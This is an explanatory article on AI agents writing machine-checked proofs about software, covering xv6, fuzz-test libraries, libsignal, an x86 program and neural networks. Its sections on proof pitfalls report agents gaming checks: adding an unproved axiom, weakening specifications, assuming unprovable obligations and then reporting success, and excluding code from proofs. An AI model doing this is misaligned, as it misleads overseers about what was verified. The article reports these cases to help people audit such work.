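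Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents poor at inventing abstractions. The agents first specified the file system in terms of raw disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the proofs stalled. The agents could finish the proofs only after the researchers insisted on describing the disk as files and directories. The agents were also weak at deciding which function should own which shared data, though they were good at completing a proof once someone had decided that.

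Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas and cases without getting closer to a proof. The researchers concluded that they had not understood the problem well enough, so they discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project needed three attempts each. In one case, two other agents reviewed the first agent's design, and the three passed it back and forth about ten times in a few hours. The first agent then finished the proofs in about two hours. The researchers also had to keep checking what had been proved. Late in the project they learned that their crash-safety theorem was vacuous and had to replace it.

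Agents made it practical to keep a proof about exact bytes up to date. Even a small change to the source code can move functions to new addresses and so affect proofs throughout the kernel. The researchers updated the proof 26 times, each time for a new version of xv6. In the 25 cases they could measure, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, because the new version added a check that changed a specification as well as addresses. The 25 repairs together used 1.8% of the agents' time.

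### The bugs

The project found 13 bugs: ten in the kernel, one in a user program and two in the Sail tools and model.

| Where | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| File system | The kernel marked a deleted file's disk record as free too early | The record could be lost until the next restart |
| File system | Programs could create files in deleted directories | The kernel could crash |
| File system | Nothing limited the number of names for one file | The count could become negative and crash the kernel |
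| File system | The kernel did not log a write that failed partway | A file's contents could change back later |
| Scheduler | It turned interrupts on too early | A core could go to sleep while a process was ready to run |
| Starting programs | The kernel did not clear old instructions from the cache | A new program could execute parts of an old one |
| Processes | A function changed a process's parent without the right lock | Another core could be using the same field |
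| Console | Two routines did not coordinate their output | The device's buffer could overflow |
| Start-up | The kernel relied on a setting that the RISC-V standard leaves off | It could not handle the resulting exceptions |
| Ending processes | A request to end process 0 marked an unused slot | A later process would end as soon as it started |
| grep, a search program | It treated a very long line as the end of the input | It ignored the rest |
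| Sail model | A core could overwrite a change to the translation table | A deleted translation could return |
| Sail's translation to Lean | It always evaluated both sides of "and" and "or" | The processor model could behave wrongly |

The first bug was a race between two processes. For every file in use, xv6 keeps a copy of its disk record in memory, with a count of how many users the copy has. When a file has been deleted and its last user lets go, the kernel frees the disk record. The race went as follows:

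1. Process A deletes a file. The kernel marks the disk record as free but has not yet reduced the count in memory, which is 1. For a moment A holds no lock.
2. Process B creates a file, and the kernel gives it the free record. The old copy is still in memory, so B shares it and the count rises to 2.
3. B deletes its new file. The count falls to 1, so the kernel assumes that somebody is still using the record and does not free it.
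4. A reduces the count to 0. It has already done its part in freeing the record, so it does nothing more. The record is now marked as in use, but no file uses it.

The bug came to light because an agent could not prove that a newly allocated record belongs only to the process that requested it. The agent once changed the kernel's code to avoid the problem and once added an unproved axiom, but the researchers caught both. The fix was to reduce the count before freeing the record. The researchers were unsure whether this would break something else in the file system, and committed it to the official version of xv6 only after proving the repaired kernel correct.

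Ordinary testing was unlikely to find the start-up bug. xv6's developers had tested the kernel only on QEMU, which emulates a whole computer and turns the missing setting on by default.

The error in the Sail model concerned a bit that the processor sets in the translation table when a program uses a page of memory. In the model, one core could read a table entry, a second core could delete the entry to free the page, and the first core could then write the entry back with the bit set. The program could then keep using memory that no longer belonged to it. The model's developers agreed that this was a mistake, and the repaired model checks and updates the entry in a single step.

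This mistake made the modelled hardware behave worse than it should, so the researchers noticed it when it blocked a proof. A model that behaves better than the hardware is more dangerous, because it makes proofs easier and the error can go unnoticed. To find such errors, the researchers ran 77 small tests on QEMU and, where the hardware allowed, on a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor, then checked that the model could produce the same results. They found 35 differences. Many were harmless, but their first disk model always carried out requests in order, while QEMU's disk sometimes did not. Their first memory model also showed every core the same order of writes, which QEMU did not always do. They corrected both models and revised the proofs.

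### What remains unproved and what remains trusted

The theorem is a safety property, so a kernel that hung at start-up would satisfy it. The researchers ran xv6 and saw that it responds, but they have not proved that every process keeps making progress. The proof requires simple locks to be taken in a fixed order, which in practice prevents deadlocks among those locks, but the top theorem does not cover this. They also have not proved that one process cannot learn another's data. seL4 has such a proof for programs in separate domains.

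However, the xv6 proof covers several things that the seL4 proofs assume, including the assembly code, the start-up code, the handling of address translation and the disk's direct access to memory, though only as the models describe them. Readers must still trust Rocq's proof kernel, the Sail model and its translation into Rocq, the models of memory and devices, and a script that copies the kernel's bytes into Rocq. The memory model allows less reordering than the RISC-V standard does, so the theorem does not apply to every RISC-V chip. The Sail model's table of recent address translations also has a fixed size and layout, and in one test QEMU kept an entry that the model would have discarded.

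The theorem must also be stated correctly. Its statement relies on about 4,600 lines of definitions, roughly 1,600 of which describe the permitted output, and on the 21,000 lines of the Sail model.

### How far xv6 is from a production kernel

xv6 runs on the simple computer that QEMU emulates, with little more than a serial console and a virtual disk. Linux has thousands of times as much code and supports a vast range of devices. xv6 also deliberately crashes when it runs out of space for file records in memory, which a production system could hardly afford to do.

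The method would be harder to apply to a larger kernel. A proof about exact bytes covers only one build, but manufacturers compile a production kernel in many configurations. Checking the xv6 proof already takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. If Heiser's square law holds, a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. Agents could do much of that work cheaply, but on xv6 they depended on two experts to find the abstractions that kept the proof manageable.

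## Deployed libraries and the Signal protocol proved with AI agents, 2026

xv6 is a teaching system. In October and November 2026, three groups used AI agents to prove theorems about compiled code closer to what people use every day. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company, on 123 open-source libraries. Google DeepMind worked on the cryptographic library behind the Signal messaging app. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 worked on a Linux program for x86 processors. Nickolai Zeldovich, one of the two researchers behind the xv6 proof, is also an author of Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

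### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Fuzzing is a common way to look for crashes in a library. A programmer writes a fuzz test, a short program that passes a string of bytes to one of the library's functions, such as one that decompresses a file. A tool then runs the test on huge numbers of random inputs and reports any that make it fail. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, does this continuously for open-source projects.

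A fuzz test already contains most of a specification. It identifies the function to call, and it treats every crash as a fault. Anthropic and Theorem turned such tests into theorems:

1. They compiled each fuzz test, together with its library, into a single program for RISC-V processors.
2. They used a model of the processor and of the Linux functions that the program calls.
3. Claude turned the test into a formal statement that, for every input x under 64 MB, the program exits normally when it runs on x.
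4. Claude wrote a proof of that statement, and Rocq checked it.

Fuzzing could never try all these inputs, but a proof can cover them with invariants. Suppose a decompressor keeps a 32-bit count of the free space in its output buffer. If 10 bytes are free and the program subtracts 12, the count wraps to 4,294,967,294. Later checks for free space then pass, and the program writes past the end of the buffer. A fuzzer finds this bug only if it generates an input that triggers such a subtraction. A proof needs the invariant that the count equals the space actually left, so the agent has to show that the program never subtracts more than the count. If the agent can't, either the proof needs another fact about the program or the program has a bug.

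According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems rule out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into a library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, and roughly 600,000 for a binary of 18,000 instructions. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the same total, though a later commentator wrote of a billion lines.

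That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction. The xv6 kernel proof has about 83, but it also covers several cores and power failures and establishes much more about what the code does.

### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

Claude found hundreds of bugs in the libraries and prepared repairs for them, OpenNET reports. It then wrote new proofs for the repaired programs. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several of the faults:

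- In a decompressor, a counter could fall below zero and cause a write outside the permitted memory.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB, and only with more than 2 GB of memory in use.
- One program could read outside its permitted memory after a particular sequence of file operations.
- The XML parser libexpat, which many other programs use, had a security vulnerability. OpenNET identifies it as CVE-2026-56132 and describes it as a buffer overflow.
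- A mistake in a program's logic let users get round a restriction on loading files.

Years of fuzzing can miss a fault like the image-decoder bug because fuzzers usually keep inputs small so that they can try many of them. A proof for inputs up to 64 MB must cover the largest ones too.

### What a no-crash theorem leaves out

A no-crash theorem does not require correct output, so an image decoder that returned a black picture for every file would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only the functions that the fuzz test calls, with the settings it uses, so code behind an option that no fuzz test turns on may still crash.

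Anthropic's tests of a different kind of bug suggest how much this omits. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 old logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own rules and may produce a wrong result without crashing. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty source code and tried four methods of finding the bugs. When Claude had to work out the rules from the code, code review found 11 bugs and informal correctness proofs found 8. When the researchers supplied the rule that each bug violated, code review found 20 and the proofs found all 21. Fuzzing with Claude's help found none without the rules and one with them.

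For these bugs, the hard part was knowing what the program should do. A fuzz test avoids that difficulty because it checks only that the program does not fail. This is why Anthropic and Theorem could cover so many libraries, and also why their theorems are weak.

Claude proved stronger properties in two smaller parts of the project. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which handles compressed data, conforms to the RFC 1950 standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows the behaviour of CPython, Python's standard implementation. The proof relies on a formal description of CPython's behaviour, so the team also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

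The theorems are also limited to single-threaded programs on a modelled RISC-V machine, where each program contains its own copy of every library it needs. Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" and load the standard C library separately, so the proofs do not cover the binaries on most computers. They are still good evidence about the source code, because a mistake there would usually show up in the RISC-V binaries too, but they do not rule out a compiler bug that affects only x86.

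A source-level proof can expose code whose behaviour the C standard does not define. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes agents that proved 22 functions of a compression library memory-safe, using CompCert's definition of C. The work exposed one such case, in which the code adds zero to a null pointer. The addition is harmless on a real processor, so a proof about the binary could miss it, but another compiler may optimise the program as if the addition never happens.

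In the liblzma project, people had to approve every change to a specification, because an agent that writes both the specification and the proof can make the specification too easy to satisfy. The fuzz tests provide some protection against this, since people had written them earlier for a different purpose.

### How Signal agrees on a key

DeepMind made the opposite trade-off and proved strong properties of a single protocol. Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages use the Signal protocol to encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. On 10 November 2026, DeepMind announced a proof about libsignal, Signal's own implementation of the protocol. DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Code, coordinates agents based on Google's Gemini models.

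The proof covers the protocol's two main parts. PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret key even if one of them is offline. In outline:

1. Bob leaves several public keys on a server. One belongs to a post-quantum scheme, which is designed to resist quantum computers. He signs the keys that he will use more than once, along with the post-quantum ones.
2. Alice fetches the keys, checks the signatures and creates a temporary key pair.
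3. She combines her private keys with Bob's public keys in three or four Diffie–Hellman calculations. Each gives a number that Bob can also compute from his private keys but an eavesdropper cannot. She also uses Bob's post-quantum key to send him a random secret.
4. She feeds all these values into a one-way function, and the output is the shared key. Bob computes the same key when he comes online.

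An eavesdropper would have to break both the Diffie–Hellman calculations and the post-quantum scheme to learn the key. Authentication is weaker. Libnanews notes that it still depends on a classical assumption, so an attacker who had a quantum computer at the time of the exchange might be able to impersonate Alice or Bob.

### How the keys change

Once Alice and Bob share a key, the Triple Ratchet changes it with every message. If K is the current key and H is a one-way function, the sender's phone encrypts the next message with H(K, 1), replaces K with H(K, 2) and deletes the old K. A thief who copies the keys from Alice's phone on Wednesday cannot run H backwards, so Tuesday's messages remain secret.

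The thief could still run H forwards and read Thursday's messages. To prevent this, the two phones regularly agree on new secrets, some from Diffie–Hellman calculations and some from a post-quantum scheme, and mix them into the key. After enough new secrets, the stolen keys are useless, provided the thief no longer has access to the phone.

Libnanews reports that DeepMind proved confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain compromises. The last property covers cases like the thief's. Libnanews does not list protection against timing leaks among the proved properties.

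### From the protocol to Arm code

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the researchers set the scope and wrote instructions for agents with different roles, such as writing specifications or proofs. The agents then defined in Lean how 64-bit Arm instructions, memory and Linux processes behave, and helped draft specifications of libsignal's cryptography. About 1.2 million lines of Lean concern the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million show that the compiled library implements the protocol. The agents picked out about 1% of the code for people to review.

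Anyone who accepts the theorem must trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions, according to Libnanews. The xv6 theorem depends on almost the same amount, but most of that is the Sail model of RISC-V, which other researchers had already used and corrected. By contrast, DeepMind's agents wrote the first version of their Arm model. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification of Signal's security goals.

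The proof also assumes that libsignal correctly implements the cryptographic primitives, the basic operations from which the protocol is built, such as encryption and the one-way function. DeepMind represented them by contracts, which state what each operation should do, but did not prove that libsignal's code for them meets those contracts. If that code carried a digit wrongly in a multiplication, the theorem would not apply to the result.

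Other projects are working on that layer. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* covers primitives including the post-quantum scheme ML-KEM. Agents wrote its 125,000 lines of proof, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. Slides by Max Tegmark describe an effort to verify curve25519-dalek, a library for the kind of arithmetic used in Diffie–Hellman. To close the gap in DeepMind's proof, somebody would have to prove that the implementations libsignal uses are correct, and show that the properties they proved match DeepMind's contracts. Even then, the security of the primitives would depend on mathematical problems that are believed, but not proved, to be hard.

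The proof covers a binary that DeepMind compiled from libsignal for Linux on Arm, with a little extra code around it. iPhones do not run Linux, so the iPhone app uses a different binary. The proof also leaves out the rest of the app, which displays the messages and stores them on the phone. Tom's Hardware therefore went too far in concluding that the proof means "Signal is safe", as did ETV Bharat in describing it as reaching the exact code that runs on devices.

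DeepMind's project took four weeks, not counting earlier work by others. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, DeepMind's researchers acknowledged that their analysis went faster because the Signal Foundation had already verified parts of the code. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, had also presented new Lean tools for a project called Signal Shot, and warned that verifying something as large as Signal would be slow and painful without them. DeepMind did not disclose what its project cost.

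### Two old bugs

DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of libsignal it verified. A proof may find no bugs because its specification is too weak. IronFleet's proof, for example, still passed with the check for repeated requests switched off. DeepMind therefore put two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code and ran the system again.

Accounts of the outcome differ. UA.News reports that the researchers could not verify the protocol with the bugs present. That would be weak evidence that the specification rules them out, because agents can fail to prove a true theorem. ETV Bharat reports that, for each bug, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version was insecure. This is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the specification forbids what those two bugs allow. It does not show that the specification would forbid other kinds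 of bugs.

### DeepMind's claims to be first

ETV Bharat quotes DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri as claiming that nobody had used AI to verify a widely deployed cryptographic protocol "at this depth", and that nobody had verified the implementation of such a protocol "by any method, with or without AI".

Kohli and Chaudhuri's claim about any method is wrong if taken literally. Researchers published a verified implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, in 2013. In 2019 researchers at Inria and Microsoft, some of whom had worked on HACL*, published LibSignal*, a verified implementation of the Signal protocol that can run in a web browser. But both were new programs written with proof in mind, and LibSignal* predates Signal's post-quantum additions. DeepMind worked on the library that Signal itself distributes. Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer,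 told ETV Bharat that earlier verification had focused on smaller portions of the code. The claim is plausible if it refers only to implementations already in wide use.

Inc. Russia reports that a competing AI tool from university researchers completed a verification project on the Signal protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had previously taken three specialists five months. Inc. Russia does not report which properties the tool proved or whether it dealt with compiled code, so DeepMind's proof may well cover more.

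### A Linux process on x86

Anthropic's proofs use RISC-V, which makes them somewhat less relevant because most servers and desktop computers have x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about a complete run of an x86 program under Linux. The program includes glibc, the C library that most Linux systems use.

Much of the difficulty comes from code that runs before the program's own. A C program's own code begins at a function called main, but glibc first has to prepare memory and choose the fastest version of various routines for the processor. One such routine, strcmp, compares two pieces of text. In musl, the simpler C library in Anthropic's binaries, strcmp compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions with 4 branches. The version glibc chose on Zellic's machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Even for a simple program,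 glibc on x86 tends to execute about ten times as many different instructions before main as musl does on RISC-V.

Lean's developers had already begun an x86 model called Kraken, which Lean (2026) describes as intended for sequential code that computes with common registers and memory. Zellic's model also has to cover how Linux starts a process, gives it memory, passes it input and ends it.

The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches main ends in a specified way. It also allows a run to crash or get stuck during glibc's setup before main, though it still limits what the program can print in that case. A program that always crashed before main could therefore satisfy the theorem. One successful run shows that this program can reach main, but not that it always will.

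The proof assumes the specific processor in Zellic's test machine, default glibc settings, a Linux kernel that always provides the memory requested, and no interference from other programs. It covers a single thread and, like Anthropic's proofs, a program that contains its own libraries. Zellic began the project in mid-September and calls the October release a research preview.

### Many weak theorems or a few strong ones

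| | Anthropic and Theorem | DeepMind | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | Cryptographic core of libsignal | One program with glibc |
| Proof | About 180 million lines of Rocq | About 6.5 million lines of Lean | Lean |
| Work | Claude, starting from existing fuzz tests | Gemini agents and human experts, four weeks | AI models and human experts, about six weeks |
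| Property | Normal exit on every input under 64 MB | Confidentiality, authentication, protection after some compromises | Runs that reach main end as specified |
| Level | Binary, RISC-V | Binary, 64-bit Arm | Binary, 64-bit x86 |
| Still trusted | Rocq's kernel, processor and Linux models, theorem statements | Lean's kernel, 26,000 lines of specifications and models, cryptographic primitives | Lean's kernel, processor and Linux models, theorem statement, assumptions about the test machine |

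A weak property can still be worth proving for many libraries. Memory-safety errors are the largest class of exploited vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, according to the liblzma paper. The same kind of theorem rules them out in an XML parser and an image decoder, so each new library needs a new proof but hardly any new specification. DeepMind's specification can't be reused in this way, because its statement about stolen keys makes sense only for a protocol that changes its keys. That statement also took experts to formulate, but a weaker theorem that libsignal never crashes would have held even if libsignal sent every message unencrypted.

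Outsiders can check the bugs more easily than the theorems. Anyone who has an input that crashes a library can run the library on it, and the libexpat fault is on a public vulnerability list. Checking a theorem means running the proof checker again and, above all, reading the statement and the definitions behind it. DeepMind and Zellic have published their proofs for this purpose, but no outside group appears to have published a full check of any of the three projects. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomed the Anthropic work but wrote that the words "formally verified" do not alone give him confidence in a system, because people use them to mean very different things.

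## What can be wrong in a proof written by AI agents

Nobody is likely to read the 180 million lines of proof behind Anthropic's theorems about open-source libraries, but a proof kernel checks every step against fixed rules. For example, one rule derives Q from P and "P implies Q". The kernel confirms that the proof has already established both, and that the conclusion is exactly the Q in the implication. The check is the same whether a mathematician, a search program or an AI agent proposed the step, and a longer proof takes more computer time to check but doesn't require more trust.

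People don't need to read most of the specifications inside a large proof. The xv6 proof contains about 85,000 lines of specifications for kernel functions and the terms they use. Suppose an agent weakened the specification of the function that acquires a lock, so that callers no longer gained ownership of the shared data. That function's proof would become easier, but the proofs of functions that call it would fail, because those functions need ownership to access the data. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could therefore review these specifications less carefully than the top theorem, whose statement doesn't mention them.

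Once the kernel accepts a proof, people can concentrate on the statement it proves. But acceptance doesn't show that the statement is the right one, that an agent's account of its work is accurate, or that the kernel is free of bugs.

### Vacuous theorems

A vacuous theorem is true only because its assumptions exclude the cases that matter. An extreme example is a theorem stating that a program gives the right answer for every whole number that is both even and odd. No such number exists, so the theorem is true of any program, and a proof assistant's kernel will accept a proof of it.

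The vacuous theorem in the xv6 project was harder to recognise. It was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed that at every restart the disk held a fresh copy of the original disk image, not whatever was on it when the power failed. Because a fresh image is always consistent, the recovery code never had a half-finished change to repair, and a kernel that corrupted its disk just before a power failure would still have satisfied the theorem.

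The researchers found this out almost by accident when the kernel proof was nearly finished. They asked an agent to confirm that every part of the project was complete and to archive the related documents, and the agent replied that the work on crash safety was unfinished. The design document for that work already described the theorem as vacuous, in one item of a long list of low-level details, but the researchers hadn't read the whole document. In the corrected model, each restart begins with the disk as the last power failure left it.

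Agents weakened other statements too. Early in the project, one file held a function's specification, its proof and the definitions that both used. Agents often changed the specification to make the proof easier, or redefined its terms so that it required less of the function. The researchers then put specifications and proofs in separate files, which made it clearer to the agents what they should not change.

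### Defects that no specification mentioned

A theorem with reasonable assumptions may still not cover a serious fault. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software in SPARK, the version of Ada designed for proof. AI agents wrote nearly all of its roughly 78,000 lines, and the proof tool established all 49,280 proof obligations. For some basic routines, such as the AES cipher, the proofs covered functional correctness. For the post-quantum schemes and most of the network protocols, they ruled out run-time errors such as overflow but did not show that the programs computed the right results.

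One defect was in the agent's implementation of FrodoKEM, a post-quantum scheme for agreeing on a key. The scheme spreads a message over a list of numbers, each carrying a few bits. How many bits depends on the parameter set, a group of sizes that users choose for the level of security they need. The agent's encoder always put two bits in each number, which is correct only for the smallest set. No number overflowed, so every proof obligation still held. The program also passed the official tests for the smallest set, which compare its output with known correct answers. The tests for the larger sets exposed the mistake.

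Another defect was in the agent's implementation of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The two sides compute each encryption key by hashing four values in a fixed order: a shared secret, a hash H of the opening exchange, a letter X that identifies the key, and a session identifier. The agent's program swapped H and X. The opening exchange doesn't use the resulting keys, so it appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet failed when the program communicated with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. Testing the program against itself would not have revealed the fault, because both copies would have computed the same wrong keys.

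The prover worked correctly in both cases, but the specification did not require the encoder or the keys to follow the standard. A fuller specification would have exposed both defects if its author had read the standards correctly. An agent that misreads a standard may write the same error into both the code and the specification, and then prove that the two match. Philipp therefore thinks the main task left to people is to check the specification against the standard.

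### What agents report about their own work

During Philipp's first attempt at ML-KEM, another post-quantum scheme, an agent told the tool to assume the obligations it could not prove, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp added a rule against this to the agents' instructions. The agents then began excluding code from the proof in many places. Philipp couldn't ban all exclusions, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to remain outside the proof. Preventing misuse therefore still depends on human review.

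Tests written by agents can be misleading too. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, a later study by Philipp, agents built programs that check the answers of automatic solvers. They also built a validator for one step of the translation that Verus performs before it calls a solver. Six independent reviews examined the formal rules behind the validator, and four found errors, although the validator had reported full success each time. In the fourth review, an agent constructed a false claim that passed every check, because two of the programs read the same text differently.

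Deliberately breaking the programs exposed further gaps. A reviewer made 18 small changes to the program that reads one class of formulas, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents' original tests missed 15 of the 18, including three that could have led to false results. The test suite now has 101 more tests and catches all 18. In another experiment, a checker with its final messages swapped still passed verification, although it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. The agents had proved that the checker reached the right decision but not that it printed that decision. They later extended the proofs to cover the printing. Separately, one of the agents' own checks compared no files because it had the wrong file names.

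The study could not determine whether the agents had made honest mistakes or had exploited weak checks. Either way, a check is more reliable if the agent that did the work neither designs nor runs it. But the reviewers in this study were also AI agents, almost all running the same model, so they may have tended to miss the same errors as the agents whose work they reviewed.

### Errors in proof checkers

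If a kernel accepts one false statement, anyone can use that statement to prove unrelated false statements. For example, if a faulty kernel accepted 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by any number n would give 0 = n. Every number would then equal 0, so every equation between numbers would be provable.

In the summer of 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, according to the news aggregator Mereja, which does not explain the fault. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians had tried to settle the conjecture for decades, so any claimed disproof was bound to attract scrutiny. A false theorem about an obscure file system might have gone unnoticed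 for much longer.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* identifies the cause of a similar error in drat-trim, a program that checks proofs that a set of logical conditions is contradictory. One test file required variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, which is not a contradiction. The file had the second condition as −010, and because of the leading zero, drat-trim read 010 as a base-8 number, which equals 8. It therefore checked the proof as if variable 8 had to be both true and false, and accepted a one-line proof that the conditions were contradictory.

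Program verifiers are much larger than proof kernels and have more places for such errors. The same study lists three known bugs in the version of Verus it used, each of which could let an ordinary program prove a false statement.

### Independent kernels and Fermat's Last Theorem

A second kernel can catch an error in the first if different people wrote it and did not make the same mistake. Lean can export a finished proof to a file, and independently written kernels, such as the Rust program nanoda, can check it. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, two separately built checkers for one kind of solver proof reached the same verdict on all 14,555 test cases, but the comparison still revealed six differences in how they read their input.

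Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents translated the xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean, and it passed the kernel checks of both proof assistants. Somebody still has to confirm that the theorem means the same in both versions.

Checking a proof with a second kernel does not help if the proof is about the wrong problem. The solver Sundance ignored commands that withdrew earlier assumptions, so it could find a contradiction that depended on a withdrawn assumption and produce a valid proof of it. A verified checker accepted the proof because the reasoning was correct for the problem Sundance had solved.

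Comparing the formal statement of a theorem with an existing one can reduce this risk, as in a recent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had turned the argument into about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Mereja reports that Lean checked the result against its standard axioms, and that another tool confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. This comparison guards against agents proving a different theorem under a famous name, but a result like this also needs checking with an independent kernel in case the first kernel has an error.

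The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, about eight times as long as the one for xv6. It is long because deriving the theorem from the axioms takes a great deal of mathematics, not because it covers a more complex system. The theorem itself fits on one line and describes no system, so it can't misdescribe a machine. The xv6 theorem depends on thousands of lines of definitions that describe a processor, its devices and the permitted output. If any of those lines misdescribes the real machine, the theorem may not apply to it.

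### How to audit an agent's proof

Somebody who doesn't intend to read a proof can still audit the result:

1. Read the top theorem and every definition it uses. Rocq can list these definitions automatically. The statement about xv6's console uses 630 of them, besides the processor model. Look for behaviour that the theorem permits but users would not accept, such as printing nothing at all.

2. List the axioms. Rocq and Lean can both print every unproved assumption a theorem depends on, however deep in the proof it lies. The list for xv6 has three entries. One is a standard principle that two functions are equal if they give the same result for every input, and the processor model needs the other two to describe certain instructions for sharing memory. The project's automated build reports this list, which is how the researchers caught the axiom that an agent had added. Run the check on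 a clean copy of the files instead of relying on an agent's summary.

3. Test the theorem on a known bug. Put the bug back into the system, as DeepMind did with libsignal. If the proof still passes, the theorem doesn't cover that bug. If it fails, look for a proof that the faulty version violates the specification, not just a report that agents could not verify it.

4. Check that the assumptions can be met in every situation the theorem is meant to cover. Kaashoek and Zeldovich argue that anyone can see that their theorem is not vacuous by running xv6 and watching it print "hello world". That test would not have exposed the error in their earlier crash-safety theorem, because a new system really does start with a fresh disk. A better test would have been to save a file, cut the power and look for the file after restarting. A real disk would still have held the file, but the disk assumed in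 the theorem would not. The researchers' tests of their machine model against QEMU and real hardware use the same principle.

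## Proofs about neural networks, from 2010

A proof about an ordinary program can use the purpose of each line, but a neural network's code is a few lines of arithmetic repeated with different numbers. In a simple network, each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, called weights, adds the results and usually applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0. Training sets the weights, which determine whether the network labels a picture a cat or a dog. A proof that the arithmetic code is correct would also hold for a network that mislabels every picture, so proofs about neural networks concern the function that the network computes with a particular set of weights.

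### Robustness, output bounds and control loops

Nobody has a precise definition of a picture of a cat, so researchers usually prove something narrower. Local robustness means that a network's decision does not change for any input within a stated distance of a given input. Let fᵢ(x) be the network's score for class i, and let c be the class with the highest score for the given input x*. The network is robust at x* up to distance ε if:

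for every x with ‖x − x*‖∞ ≤ ε, and every class i, f_c(x) ≥ fᵢ(x)

Here ‖x − x*‖∞ is the largest change to any number in the input. If ε is 8/255, each colour value in an ordinary picture may rise or fall by up to 8 of its 255 steps. A picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so one theorem can cover about 10^3,780 pictures.

Robustness does not require a network's labels to be correct. A network that labels every picture a cat is perfectly robust, because changing the picture never changes the label. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network provably labels correctly after any permitted change. High certified accuracy does not guarantee that the network will label a new picture correctly.

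A proof can also bound a network's output over a whole region of inputs, which is most useful when the inputs are physical quantities. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. The inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and the output is advice such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. They proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

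When a network controls a vehicle, each output affects the next input, so the proof has to cover the whole loop. As with programs, proving safety requires an invariant, here a set of safe states that the vehicle never leaves, and proving that the vehicle eventually settles requires a quantity that keeps shrinking. Both proofs depend on a model of the vehicle's motion. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone benchmark in which that model is a small trained network. A theorem about the benchmark applies to a real drone only to the extent that this network predicts how the drone moves.

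### One small network, three methods

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

Interval bound propagation carries ranges through the network, as abstract interpretation does for programs. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 2. The same is true of x₁ − x₂, so y ≤ 4. This bound is correct but too weak, because the ranges do not record that the sum and the difference depend on the same x₂. The sum reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1, and the difference only if x₂ is −1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once.

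A linear relaxation keeps that connection. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1, so

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which makes the bound tighter, but it is still above 2.5.

Splitting on the sign of each ReLU's input gives the exact answer, because the network is linear within each case:

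| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | y | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not negative | Not negative | 2x₁ | 2 |
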